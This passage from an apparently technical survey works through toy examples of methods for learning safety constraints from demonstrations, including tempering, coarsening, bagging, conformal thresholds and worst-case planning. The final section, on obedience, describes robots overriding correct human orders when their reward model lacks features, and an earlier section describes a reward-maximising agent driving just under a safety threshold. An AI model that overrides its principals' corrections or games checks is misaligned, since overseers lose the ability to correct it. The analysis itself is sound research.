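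Learning more flexible shapes also takes more demonstrations. In the earlier corridor with two forbidden doors, a learner whose class includes the true rule needs to see one stop on the strip between the doors. Only one permitted stop in 60 happens there, so it takes about 180 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the class can forbid any of ten equal parts of the strip separately, the learner needs to see a stop on each part, which takes about 1,800 demonstrations on average. Until then, the likelihood favours forbidding every part where nobody has stopped, and only the prior or a penalty on strictness can counteract this.

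Kim and colleagues recommend varied tasks, which can produce such stops sooner. A designer can also ask demonstrators to stop in the disputed places, if that is safe.

The class can still be incomplete after a feature is added. Suppose the limit near schools is 20 km/h, one dry trip in ten passes a school, and the learner has a feature for rain but not for schools. It will again assign a probability near 1 to 50 km/h being legal on every dry road. The posterior predictive check has to be repeated within each weather group, and the surplus of trips below 20 km/h would take about 270 dry trips to reach 2 standard deviations.

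## Corrections that widen or recalibrate the uncertainty

A larger class of candidate constraints can still leave out the true one. Some corrections therefore keep the same class and either change how much weight the data get or check the learner's output against labelled examples. Most of these correct the posterior's width but not its centre.

### Tempering the likelihood

Tempered Bayes, also known as generalized Bayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

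P_η(C | D) ∝ P(D | C)^η × P(C)

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. At η = 0.5, 100 demonstrations count as 50. In smooth models with plenty of data, the posterior widens by a factor of 1/√η and its centre hardly moves. In the earlier example of a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the real variance is 9, η = 1/9 would raise the coverage of the 95% interval from 49% to 95%. But the designer doesn't know the real variance, so has to choose η from the data.

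A wrong model can also keep the posterior away from the best candidate for a long time, as simulations in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) show. In the simplest simulation, half of the data points are exactly (0, 0), and the rest have an x between −1 and 1 and a y that is noise around zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes equal noise everywhere. The best candidate is the flat line y = 0, which is also the true average of y at every x, so only the assumption about noise is wrong. After 100 points, ordinary Bayes still overfits and predicts badly.

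In larger simulations, four variables affected the outcome and the learner could choose among up to 50 or up to 100. Ordinary Bayes needed a very large sample to recover, and a larger one with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but they haven't proved this, and they acknowledge that they chose the example to cause problems.

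Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η as follows:

1. For each η on a grid from 1 down to 1/256, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations.
2. For each candidate, compute the loss on observation i, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave it. Average this loss over the posterior.
3. Add up the averages over all i, and pick the η with the smallest total.

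Step 2 averages the losses instead of the predictions because scoring the averaged prediction would favour a posterior that hedges between candidates that disagree. For example, if the posterior is split evenly between two candidates that give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average loss is 1.20. In the simulations, scoring the averaged prediction left η close to 1. Bochkina also notes that a designer can't learn η in the usual Bayesian way, by giving it a prior, because η describes an error in the model.

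SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted well. In the larger simulations it needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of the points carried almost no information. It succeeded by finding the pseudo-true candidate, which was the right answer in these regressions. But in the driver example, the pseudo-true candidate is a limit of 50 km/h on all roads, which is not the true constraint.

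### Which way of choosing η works best

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods of choosing η. One sets η so that the learner expects to gain as much information from the data as it would if the model were right. Another matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which refits the model to reweighted data. The last, generalized posterior calibration, resamples the data many times and adjusts η until 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate.

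All four methods worked when the model was only slightly wrong. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on one of the variables, only the calibration method's 95% intervals had about 95% coverage. The average error of the estimates was nearly the same for all four, which confirmed that η mainly affects the spread. The calibration method needs a lot of computation, and nobody has formally proved that its intervals are valid.

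In another test, the uncertainty was centred on the wrong value. The task was to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients start to feel better. Using a curve of the wrong shape, every method had poor coverage when the shape was badly wrong, and coverage fell as the sample grew even when the shape was only slightly wrong. Wu and Martin got 95% coverage by dropping the curve and scoring each possible threshold by how often it disagreed with the patients' own reports. Their solution needs labelled data, and a set of safe demonstrations contains no examples labelled unsafe.

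### Tempering a speed limit

For the driver, tempering turns the likelihood v⁻ⁿ into v^(−ηn), so the 95% interval runs from the highest recorded speed m to m × 20^(1/(ηn−1)). With 100 trips and m = 50, setting η = 0.5 widens the interval from 50–51.5 km/h to about 50–53.2. Setting η = 0.1 widens it to 50–69.7, the same interval that ten trips with the same m would give without tempering. No positive η extends the interval down to 30, because a limit of 30 gives the fast dry trips a probability of zero, which stays zero when raised to any positive power.

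Tempering corrects the interval's width here. If a share d of the trips is dry, the tempered interval contains the pseudo-true limit of 50 km/h with probability 1 − 0.05^(d/η) for large n. Setting η = d makes this probability exactly 95%, so with half the trips dry, η = 0.5 raises coverage from 78% to 95%. But the learner now assigns only 85% probability, down from 98%, to the true statement that 52 km/h is illegal, and it still assigns zero probability to 45 km/h being illegal in the rain.

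SafeBayes can't choose η for this model. Whenever a trip is faster than all earlier ones, the posterior from those earlier trips still puts some probability on limits below the new speed. Those limits give the trip zero probability and so an infinite loss, which makes the total loss infinite for every η. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes also requires a bound on how many times more probable one candidate can make an observation than another, and hard constraints have no such bound.

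Tempering a hard-constraint likelihood adds only looser constraints to those the learner finds plausible, so it can help when the learner is too strict. In the corridor with two forbidden doors, 50 demonstrations made a ban on the whole stretch 4 million times as probable as a ban on door A alone. Tempering with η = 0.1 reduces the odds to about 4.6 to 1. The over-strict rule then has a probability of 70% instead of near certainty, and the remaining 30% is on rules that each leave one forbidden door open.

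A likelihood that allows occasional violations changes the result. In the earlier model with slips on 5% of trips, neither a limit of 30 nor one of 50 has a likelihood of zero. With 100 trips, half of them wet, the odds in favour of 50 depend on η:

| η | Odds of 50 over 30 | Reported chance that 45 km/h is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 trillion to 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 million to 1 | practically 0 |
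| 0.1 | 28 to 1 | 3.5% |

At η = 0.1, an agent that accepts at most a 1% chance of a violation would slow down to 30 km/h. But the reported chance that 45 is illegal is still far too low, since 45 is illegal on 50% of trips. An η this small also discards good evidence. After 100 dry trips, the learner would favour the true limit of 50 over 60 by only about 6 to 1.

### Coarsened posteriors

A fixed η only delays false certainty, because the odds still grow exponentially with n. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use a power that shrinks as data accumulate. They assume that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of data that one of the candidates produced. The learner therefore scores each candidate by the probability that it would produce data within some distance of the recorded data, rather than the probability that it would produce exactly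 those data. That distance is uncertain, with an average of 1/α.

If the distance is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The data then count as n/(1 + n/α) observations, a number that never exceeds α. In Miller and Dunson's example, a learner tests whether a coin is fair when recording errors have shifted the share of heads to 51%. With enough tosses, ordinary Bayes rejects fairness. A coarsened posterior with α = 1,250, which tolerates a shift of about two percentage points, still favours fairness. If the share is 56%, the coarsened posterior rejects fairness too.

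With α = 100, the driver's interval never becomes narrower than 50 to 51.5 km/h, however many trips there are. For the two bridges, the interval for the penalty stays at least as wide as 1.4 ± 0.4. This avoids the false precision of ordinary Bayes but doesn't shift either interval.

Other distances can move the centre, because a candidate no longer needs to allow every recorded trip. Miller and Dunson's definition permits, for example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, used earlier as a test of fit. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) presents a method that approximately maximises a coarsened likelihood based on total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If half the trips are wet, the best single limit is about 42 km/h under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 37.5 km/h under total variation. Both limits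 are too high for wet roads and too low for dry ones.

These methods tend to treat the less common condition as the corruption. Total variation gives a limit of 50 if a tenth of the trips are wet, as if the wet trips were errors, and about 31 if nine tenths are wet. The methods therefore don't protect a designer who expects rain to be rare in the recordings.

Setting α is also difficult. Lai and colleagues (2026) note that the usual procedure repeats the whole posterior computation dozens of times, in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. They found coarsening robust in many scenarios, but report that it has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations.

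### Bagged posteriors

A bagged posterior is an average of many posteriors, each computed from a dataset drawn with replacement from the recorded one. Its variance is the average variance of the individual posteriors plus the variance of their means. The second part measures how much the posterior mean depends on which demonstrations the learner happened to receive. In the notation used earlier, when the resampled datasets are as large as the original, the covariance is (H⁻¹ + H⁻¹JH⁻¹)/n, where the second term is the sandwich covariance.

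Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, test such methods without specifying a correct parameter. If two independent datasets each give a valid 95% interval for the same quantity, the intervals must overlap at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. In their simulated example, the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 5. Their formula gives a 42% probability of overlap for ordinary Bayes and more than 99% for the bagged posterior. Across six simulated datasets, one of the ordinary intervals contained the true mean, compared with all six of the bagged intervals.

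The resampling has to match how the data arose. In the bridge example, ten experts cross each day and all see the same lion. If the learner resamples individual crossings, it breaks up the days, and the interval after 100 days widens only from ±0.13 to ±0.18. If it resamples whole days, the interval widens to ±0.33, close to the ±0.31 that the real variation requires, but its centre stays at 1.4.

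Computing dozens of posteriors is slow, so Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, replace each one with a simpler distribution that is quick to fit. The common choice treats all parameters as independent, which usually makes the uncertainty too small, but averaging over resampled datasets recovers the correlations. They prove that, for large samples, the resulting credible sets contain the pseudo-true parameter at least as often as stated. In simulations with two correlated parameters, about 30 resampled datasets were enough to approximate the full posterior closely, even with only 50 observations. The theorem assumes that the likelihood changes smoothly near the pseudo-true value, so it doesn't cover hard limits.

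Unlike tempering, bagging can give probability to a hard limit that one of the trips violates. In the recordings with 999 wet trips and one dry trip at 50 km/h, ordinary Bayes is nearly certain of a limit of about 50. About 37% of the resampled datasets leave out the dry trip, so the bagged posterior gives a probability of about 37% to a limit of about 30. This protects against a single unusual trip or careless demonstrator, but it doesn't help if fast trips are common. With 100 trips, 20 of them above 30 km/h, the chance that a resampled dataset omits all 20 is about 2 in 10 billion.

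The papers discussed above test these three corrections on regressions, mixtures, time series and neural networks, but none applies its method to constraints inferred from demonstrations. The figures for the driver, the corridor and the bridges are calculations on toy examples, and whether the corrections help a real constraint learner seems to be an open question.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a threshold using labelled examples that the learner didn't train on. Suppose reviewers watch simulated trips and collect 99 they judge illegal. The designer sorts these by speed and flags every future trip at least as fast as the 90th fastest. A new illegal trip is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, so the threshold catches it with 90% probability. This holds without a correct class of constraints, or any class at all, as long as the trips are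 exchangeable, meaning that the new trip and the labelled ones were equally likely to come in any order.

If the reviewed trips have speeds spread evenly from 0 to 70 km/h and half of them are on wet roads, two thirds of the illegal trips are on wet roads and the threshold is about 36 km/h. This threshold is much better than 50 km/h, although neither it nor the learner uses the weather. The reviewers could see the road, so their labels contain information that the recorded speeds lack.

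The 90% is an average over conditions, since the threshold catches every illegal dry trip but only 85% of the illegal wet ones. If all the reviewed trips had been dry, the threshold would have been 52 km/h. In weather that is wet half the time, that threshold would catch only 60% of illegal trips, and only 45% of those on wet roads. The labelled examples therefore have to come from the conditions in which the agent will operate.

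An agent that maximises reward also breaks exchangeability. It will drive at just under 36 km/h on every trip, so all of its wet trips are illegal and the threshold catches none of them. On those trips it exceeds the limit by about 6 km/h instead of 20, which is an improvement, but the 90% figure no longer applies. The designer would have to label the agent's trips, and label new ones each time the agent adapts.

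*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) is the closest application to learned constraints. It uses human feedback to build a region that covers, on average, at least a fraction 1 − ε of future unsafe states, for any number N of labelled unsafe states. When the method uses only unsafe examples, this average is at most 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1). Over 1,000 repetitions with N = 30, the average coverage lay between the two bounds. Coverage from a single calibration can fall below the lower bound. With 30 independent examples and a 90% target, the ordinary version of the method has about a 4% chance of covering less than 80%.

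*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a controller calibrated on recorded failures in which a robot spilled the contents of a bottle. The controller switches to a fallback when a planned sequence of actions looks likely to cause a spill. In both papers, the examples of unsafe behaviour come from labels, which inverse methods don't have.

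A valid guarantee provides little information about the shape of the unsafe region. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain a future sample with the promised probability and still not be close to the full set it approximates. For example, if 5% of illegal trips happen near schools, a threshold that catches 90% of illegal trips could miss all of that 5%.

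The table compares the corrections for the driver after 100 trips. Half the trips were wet, and the highest speed was 50 km/h. The last column gives the speed of a cautious agent on a wet road, where the limit is 30 km/h. The agent drives at the lower end of its 95% interval, or just below the conformal threshold.

| Correction | Error it addresses | Result (km/h) | Speed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
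| None | None | 50 to 51.5 | 50 |
| Tempering, η = 0.5 | Width | 50 to 53.2 | 50 |
| Coarsening with relative entropy, α = 100 | Width | 50 to 53.2 | 50 |
| Bagging, if the fastest trips are 1 km/h apart | Width, and the centre if very few trips contradict the stricter limit | about 47 to 52 | 47 |
| Conformal threshold from labelled trips in both kinds of weather | Centre | flags trips above about 36 | 36 |

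## What to do when no candidate constraint can be trusted

Suppose a test has shown that no single speed limit fits the driver's trips. Finding the cause may take the designer weeks, and in the meantime the agent needs a fallback rule for what to do when it can't trust its candidate constraints. Each rule has a trigger, such as a failed test, and an action, such as stopping. A rule gives no protection if its trigger misses the problem, but a trigger that fires too easily wastes time or money.

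### Stopping to ask

A learner that already infers situational confidence, β, can use it to decide when to stop relying on its candidates. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person on a task such as moving an object could stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every hypothesis θ.

The threshold ε is hard to set in advance. In the laptop experiment, the pooled β was only about 1 even though the robot had the right feature. With ε = 10, the robot would have asked people to explain a rule it could already represent. With ε = 0.1, it would have continued, and it would still have stopped for the people who kept the cup away from their bodies, whose β was at the bottom of the scale. Choosing 0.1 required data from both cases.

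No threshold helps if a known feature explains the input by coincidence, as the laptop did for some of the people who were thinking of their clothes. The original driver poses the opposite problem, because their β is 0 even if the candidates are right, so the agent would ask about every road.

To judge how bad a stop is, the designer needs something to compare it with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes the baseline value, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this value counts as detrimental, though not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. An agent that stops halfway through a task can fall below it too. For example, a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway does worse than one that never left the garage.

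Measured from that baseline, let a completed trip be worth g, an accident −L and a stop −s, and let p be the probability that carrying on ends in an accident. Stopping is better if

p > (g + s) / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 99, a harmless stop (s = 0) is worthwhile if p is above 1%. If stopping causes a loss of 4, p has to be above 5%. The learner's posterior can't be used to estimate p, because it is calculated on the assumption that one of the candidates is right.

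Asking also requires someone who knows the answer and has time to give it. A car at 50 km/h, for example, travels about 140 metres in the ten seconds a short question and answer might take.

### Ignoring the input, or weighting it

Bobu and colleagues say that it may be appropriate for assistive robots that work close to a person to dismiss a correction that no hypothesis explains and carry on with the task. This avoids the false learning seen in their user study, but the robot also doesn't learn what the person wanted.

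Discarding the input is dangerous if it was a warning. Suppose the cup holds hot coffee, and the woman pushes the arm because the coffee is about to spill on her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so β is low. It discards the push, plans with the same objective as before, and moves back towards her.

An input that no candidate explains may be an accidental bump or evidence of a rule missing from the class, and a low β doesn't distinguish the two. If ignoring a warning is 100 times as bad as yielding to a bump, discarding unexplained inputs is the better policy only if fewer than about one in a hundred of them are warnings. The designer can avoid part of this choice by separating learning from acting. The robot can leave its weights unchanged, which prevents false learning, and still hold its position until someone explains the push.

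Bobu and colleagues also describe planners that use the inferred confidence without any threshold. One minimises the expected cost under the updated belief b(θ), and the other also multiplies each cost by its confidence:

minimise Σ b(θ) × C_θ(plan), or minimise Σ b(θ) × β̄(θ) × C_θ(plan)

Here C_θ is the cost under hypothesis θ, β̄(θ) is the average β for that hypothesis, and the sum runs over all hypotheses.

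If every hypothesis has a β of about 0, the input is equally probable under all of them, so the belief returns to the prior and the first planner ignores the input. The second planner multiplies all costs by nearly the same small number, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. When no hypothesis can be trusted, both planners therefore act like a robot that discards the input, and neither becomes more careful.

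The confidence weights matter only when some hypotheses explain the input better than others. Suppose "stay near the table" has a probability of 70% and an average β of 0.1, while "avoid the laptop" has a probability of 30% and an average β of 10. Multiplying these gives weights of 0.07 and 3, so the laptop almost entirely determines the plan. This is good if the person cared about the laptop, but bad if the laptop only happened to be in the same direction as the person's clothes.

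### Reserving probability for "none of these"

A designer can also allow for the possibility that every candidate is wrong by adding a hypothesis called "none of these". It needs a prior probability, say 1%, and a prediction about the data so that Bayes' rule can compare it with the others. For the driver, it could predict only that some unknown share of trips is below 30 km/h, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The competing hypothesis is a limit of 50 km/h, which predicts a share of 60%.

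Under "none of these", every possible count of slow trips is equally probable, so any particular count k out of n trips has probability 1/(n + 1). Its odds against the limit of 50 are therefore

(1/99) × [1/(n + 1)] / [probability of exactly k slow trips out of n, if the share is 60%]

If half of 100 trips are wet, about 80 are below 30 km/h. Under a limit of 50, that count has a probability of about 1 in 95,000, compared with 1 in 101 under "none of these". This ratio of 940 raises the probability of "none of these" from 1% to about 90%. If only a tenth of the trips are wet, about 64 are slow. Under a limit of 50, that count has a probability of 5.9%, about six times its probability under "none of these", so the probability of "none of these" falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

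| Wet trips | Trips | Trips below 30 km/h | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 64 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 640 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,280 | 19% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 1,600 | 53% |

When a tenth of the trips are wet, the extra hypothesis's probability falls at first and takes about 1,000 trips to return to its initial value. During that time, an agent that drives at 50 km/h breaks the limit on one trip in ten, and the learner is more confident in the limit it has inferred than it was before seeing any data.

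The result also depends on details that the designer has to guess. The calculation counts trips below 30 km/h, which happens to be the wet limit. With the same 100 half-wet trips, the probability of "none of these" is 30% if the calculation counts trips below 25 km/h, and 3% if it counts trips below 40 km/h. The probability also falls when the rival model is more flexible. The earlier model with a preference for low speeds predicts that 74% of trips are below 30 km/h, and compared with that model, "none of these" has a probability of about 0.3%.

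Even at a probability of 90%, the hypothesis contains no information about which speeds are illegal. The designer has to attach an action to it, such as pulling over, and choose how probable the hypothesis must be before the agent takes that action. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same 80 slow trips give a probability of 48%, so an agent with a 50% threshold would pull over under the 1% prior but not under the 0.1% prior, though both priors look reasonable.

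### Staying where the demonstrators have been

A cautious agent could refuse to do anything that no demonstrator has done. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method that can support this rule. The method is the predecessor of the box method described earlier and makes no assumption about the number or shape of the forbidden regions.

The method divides the space of relevant quantities, such as positions, into a grid. As in the box method, it treats visited places as safe and uses trajectories with a lower objective value to infer which places must be unsafe, but it labels each cell separately instead of fitting a shape.

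In a 5-by-5 grid, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells before any demonstrations. Four demonstrations leave only eight cells unvisited, which reduces the possible sets to 256. Ruling out sets that would have allowed a lower-cost trajectory leaves three. These differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe, and no task in the grid has a shortcut that crosses only one of them.

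The method can't learn much about the inside of a forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that if the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, every cell that can be proved unsafe lies within Δx of the region's edge. A trajectory that reaches deeper has to cross other unsafe cells on the way, so the algorithm can't determine which of them made it unsafe. It can label the remaining cells by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This improved results in their experiments, but those labels are not guaranteed to be correct.

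When Chou and colleagues later compared the grid method with their box method on the U-shape and the diagonal bar, every region that the grid method marked as safe was safe. But the grid method covered little of the space because it doesn't extrapolate beyond the observed trajectories. It also wrongly marked some cells as unsafe for the diagonal bar, which doesn't line up with the grid.

Staying within visited cells limits what a robot can do. On the tiled floor, the grid method would guarantee only the eight tiles visited in the two demonstrations, as would the box method with a spare rectangle. These tiles form two separate groups of four, so a robot restricted to them could repeat either walk but never get from one group to the other. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. A robot arm's hand has three position coordinates and three angles, and dividing each into ten intervals gives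 a million cells, of which a demonstration of 100 steps visits at most 100.

In the driver example, the rule also fails to provide safety, which would have led some designers to accept this drawback. If speeds up to 50 km/h are divided into cells 1 km/h wide and half the trips are wet, the driver has missed about nine of the 50 cells after 100 trips, so the rule might ban 43 km/h while allowing 42 and 44. After 1,000 trips, the driver has almost certainly covered every cell, and the rule allows every speed up to 50 km/h in any weather. An agent that wants to arrive early then drives at 50 km/h in the rain, even though it uses only speeds that the driver demonstrated.

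The guarantee requires that no cell contain both safe and unsafe states. If the grid leaves out the weather, the cell for 45 km/h contains both dry trips, where that speed is legal, and wet trips, where it isn't. A finer grid can't separate them because it only divides speed into smaller ranges.

### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) studies an agent that encounters something its designer never thought about. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass but no lava, and then the robot encounters lava.

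The method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, instead of as the definition of it. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward w̃ if it produces good behaviour in the training maps according to her true reward w*:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The lava feature is always zero in training, so its weight in w* doesn't affect this probability, and the update leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the calculation by treating w̃ as β demonstrations with the features φ̃, so the method is closely related to learning from demonstrations.

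The robot still has to act while it is uncertain. Suppose it draws three possible reward weights for a lava tile from its posterior, −10, 0 and 5, and each step has a reward of −1. A path over one lava tile takes four steps, and a detour around it takes six. The average weight for lava is −1.7, so the short path has an expected reward of −5.7, compared with −6 for the detour. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives over the lava. In the worst of the three cases, the short path has a reward of −14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

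The robot can plan for the worst single set of weights over the whole trajectory or for the worst weights at each step. Suppose a path crosses moss and gravel, both new to the robot. One sampled set of weights gives −10 for moss and +10 for gravel, and another gives the reverse. Over the whole trajectory, the values cancel under either set, so the path looks harmless. With the worst weights at each step, the robot counts −10 for both terrains and avoids the path. The step-by-step version was much more robust in the experiments, probably because it needs only one sample with a bad value for each terrain, rather than a single sample that is bad for all of them.

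The planner also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case. If the starting state always counts as zero, the robot tends to stay in place when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the average features from training, the robot tries to behave as it would have in training. The training average worked best in the experiments, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and training maps.

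The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers per tile, drawn at random around averages that depended on the terrain. In both, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the one that took Alice's reward literally. All methods were much worse at avoiding lava when a classifier first labelled every tile as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

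This caution is a drawback if the new things are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same planner would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. A delivery robot in a city meets new objects all day, so avoiding them all could leave it with few routes.

The rule also fails if the new state doesn't look new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method is unlikely to work if the features are a tile's colour values. Suppose the target is yellow, the grass green and the lava red. Pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green, so any weighted sum of colours values the target as much as lava and grass together. Any weights that value the target above the grass therefore give lava a positive value, and the worst-case planner has no reason to avoid it. Later work also depends on the features. *Active Inverse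 Reward Design* (2018) assumes a weighted sum of features that were specified beforehand or learned by another method, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious policy as one that prefers states whose features give similar rewards under all the sampled weights.

For the driver's learner, 50 km/h in the rain doesn't look new either, so the planner doesn't avoid it. Inverse reward design could help if the car had a moisture sensor and all its recordings came from dry roads. The first wet road would then change a reading that had always been constant, and the planner could use that change as a signal to drive cautiously.

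### Obeying a person when the model fits badly

A person at the scene may know something the learner doesn't. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an owner who takes over from her self-driving car because it is going too fast in the snow. The car should let her, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person who knows the true reward orders an action at each step but sometimes chooses badly. The robot can obey, or it can estimate the person's reward from the orders so far and take the action that is best under that estimate. If its model is right, the best robot that uses estimates earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, because it learns to correct the person's mistakes.

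If a robot's reward model lacks a feature, the robot may override correct orders. Suppose a car can drive at 20, 30 or 50 km/h and models the passenger's reward using only speed. A passenger who likes speed should order 50, and one who dislikes it should order 20. No weight on speed makes 30 the best choice, so the car treats an order to drive at 30 in the rain as a mistake and ignores it.

Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions and random features. Robots whose models lacked features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had superfluous features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually reached the largest possible advantage over it.

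The difference arises because, with one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can ever be best out of the ten. With nine or more randomly drawn features, each of the ten is best under some set of weights, so a robot with many features can find weights that justify almost any order it receives. Extra boxes similarly made the box method more cautious, so in both cases including too many features or boxes is safer than including too few.

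The same property gives a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under those weights. With a good model, it nearly always should. If the share of matches is below 1 − ε, the robot concludes that its features are incomplete and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. The test uses the maximum-likelihood estimate because a robot with a prior might reject an early order even with the right features. In the simulations, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

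A robot that discards input its model can't explain will discard the owner's correction and keep driving too fast in the snow. A robot that obeys such input will slow down, but it will also repeat the person's mistakes, including the child's.

Ten orders may not be enough to reveal the gap. If a tenth of the passenger's orders come on wet roads, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten do. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 90%. When none of the first ten do, the car passes the test and, under the rule as Milli and colleagues state it, never repeats it, so it will ignore the first order to slow down for rain. A designer could let the car repeat the test throughout its life, but it would still learn of each new gap only after someone gave an order it couldn't explain.

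The rule also works only when someone is there to give orders, so it does nothing for an empty car on its way to collect a passenger. With a passenger on board, the car would obey an unexplained order to drive faster. A designer might have the car immediately obey unexplained orders to slow down but ask before obeying unexplained orders to speed up. That suits a wet street with a limit of 30, but on a motorway slip road, where the car has to match the speed of the traffic, slowing down can be more dangerous.
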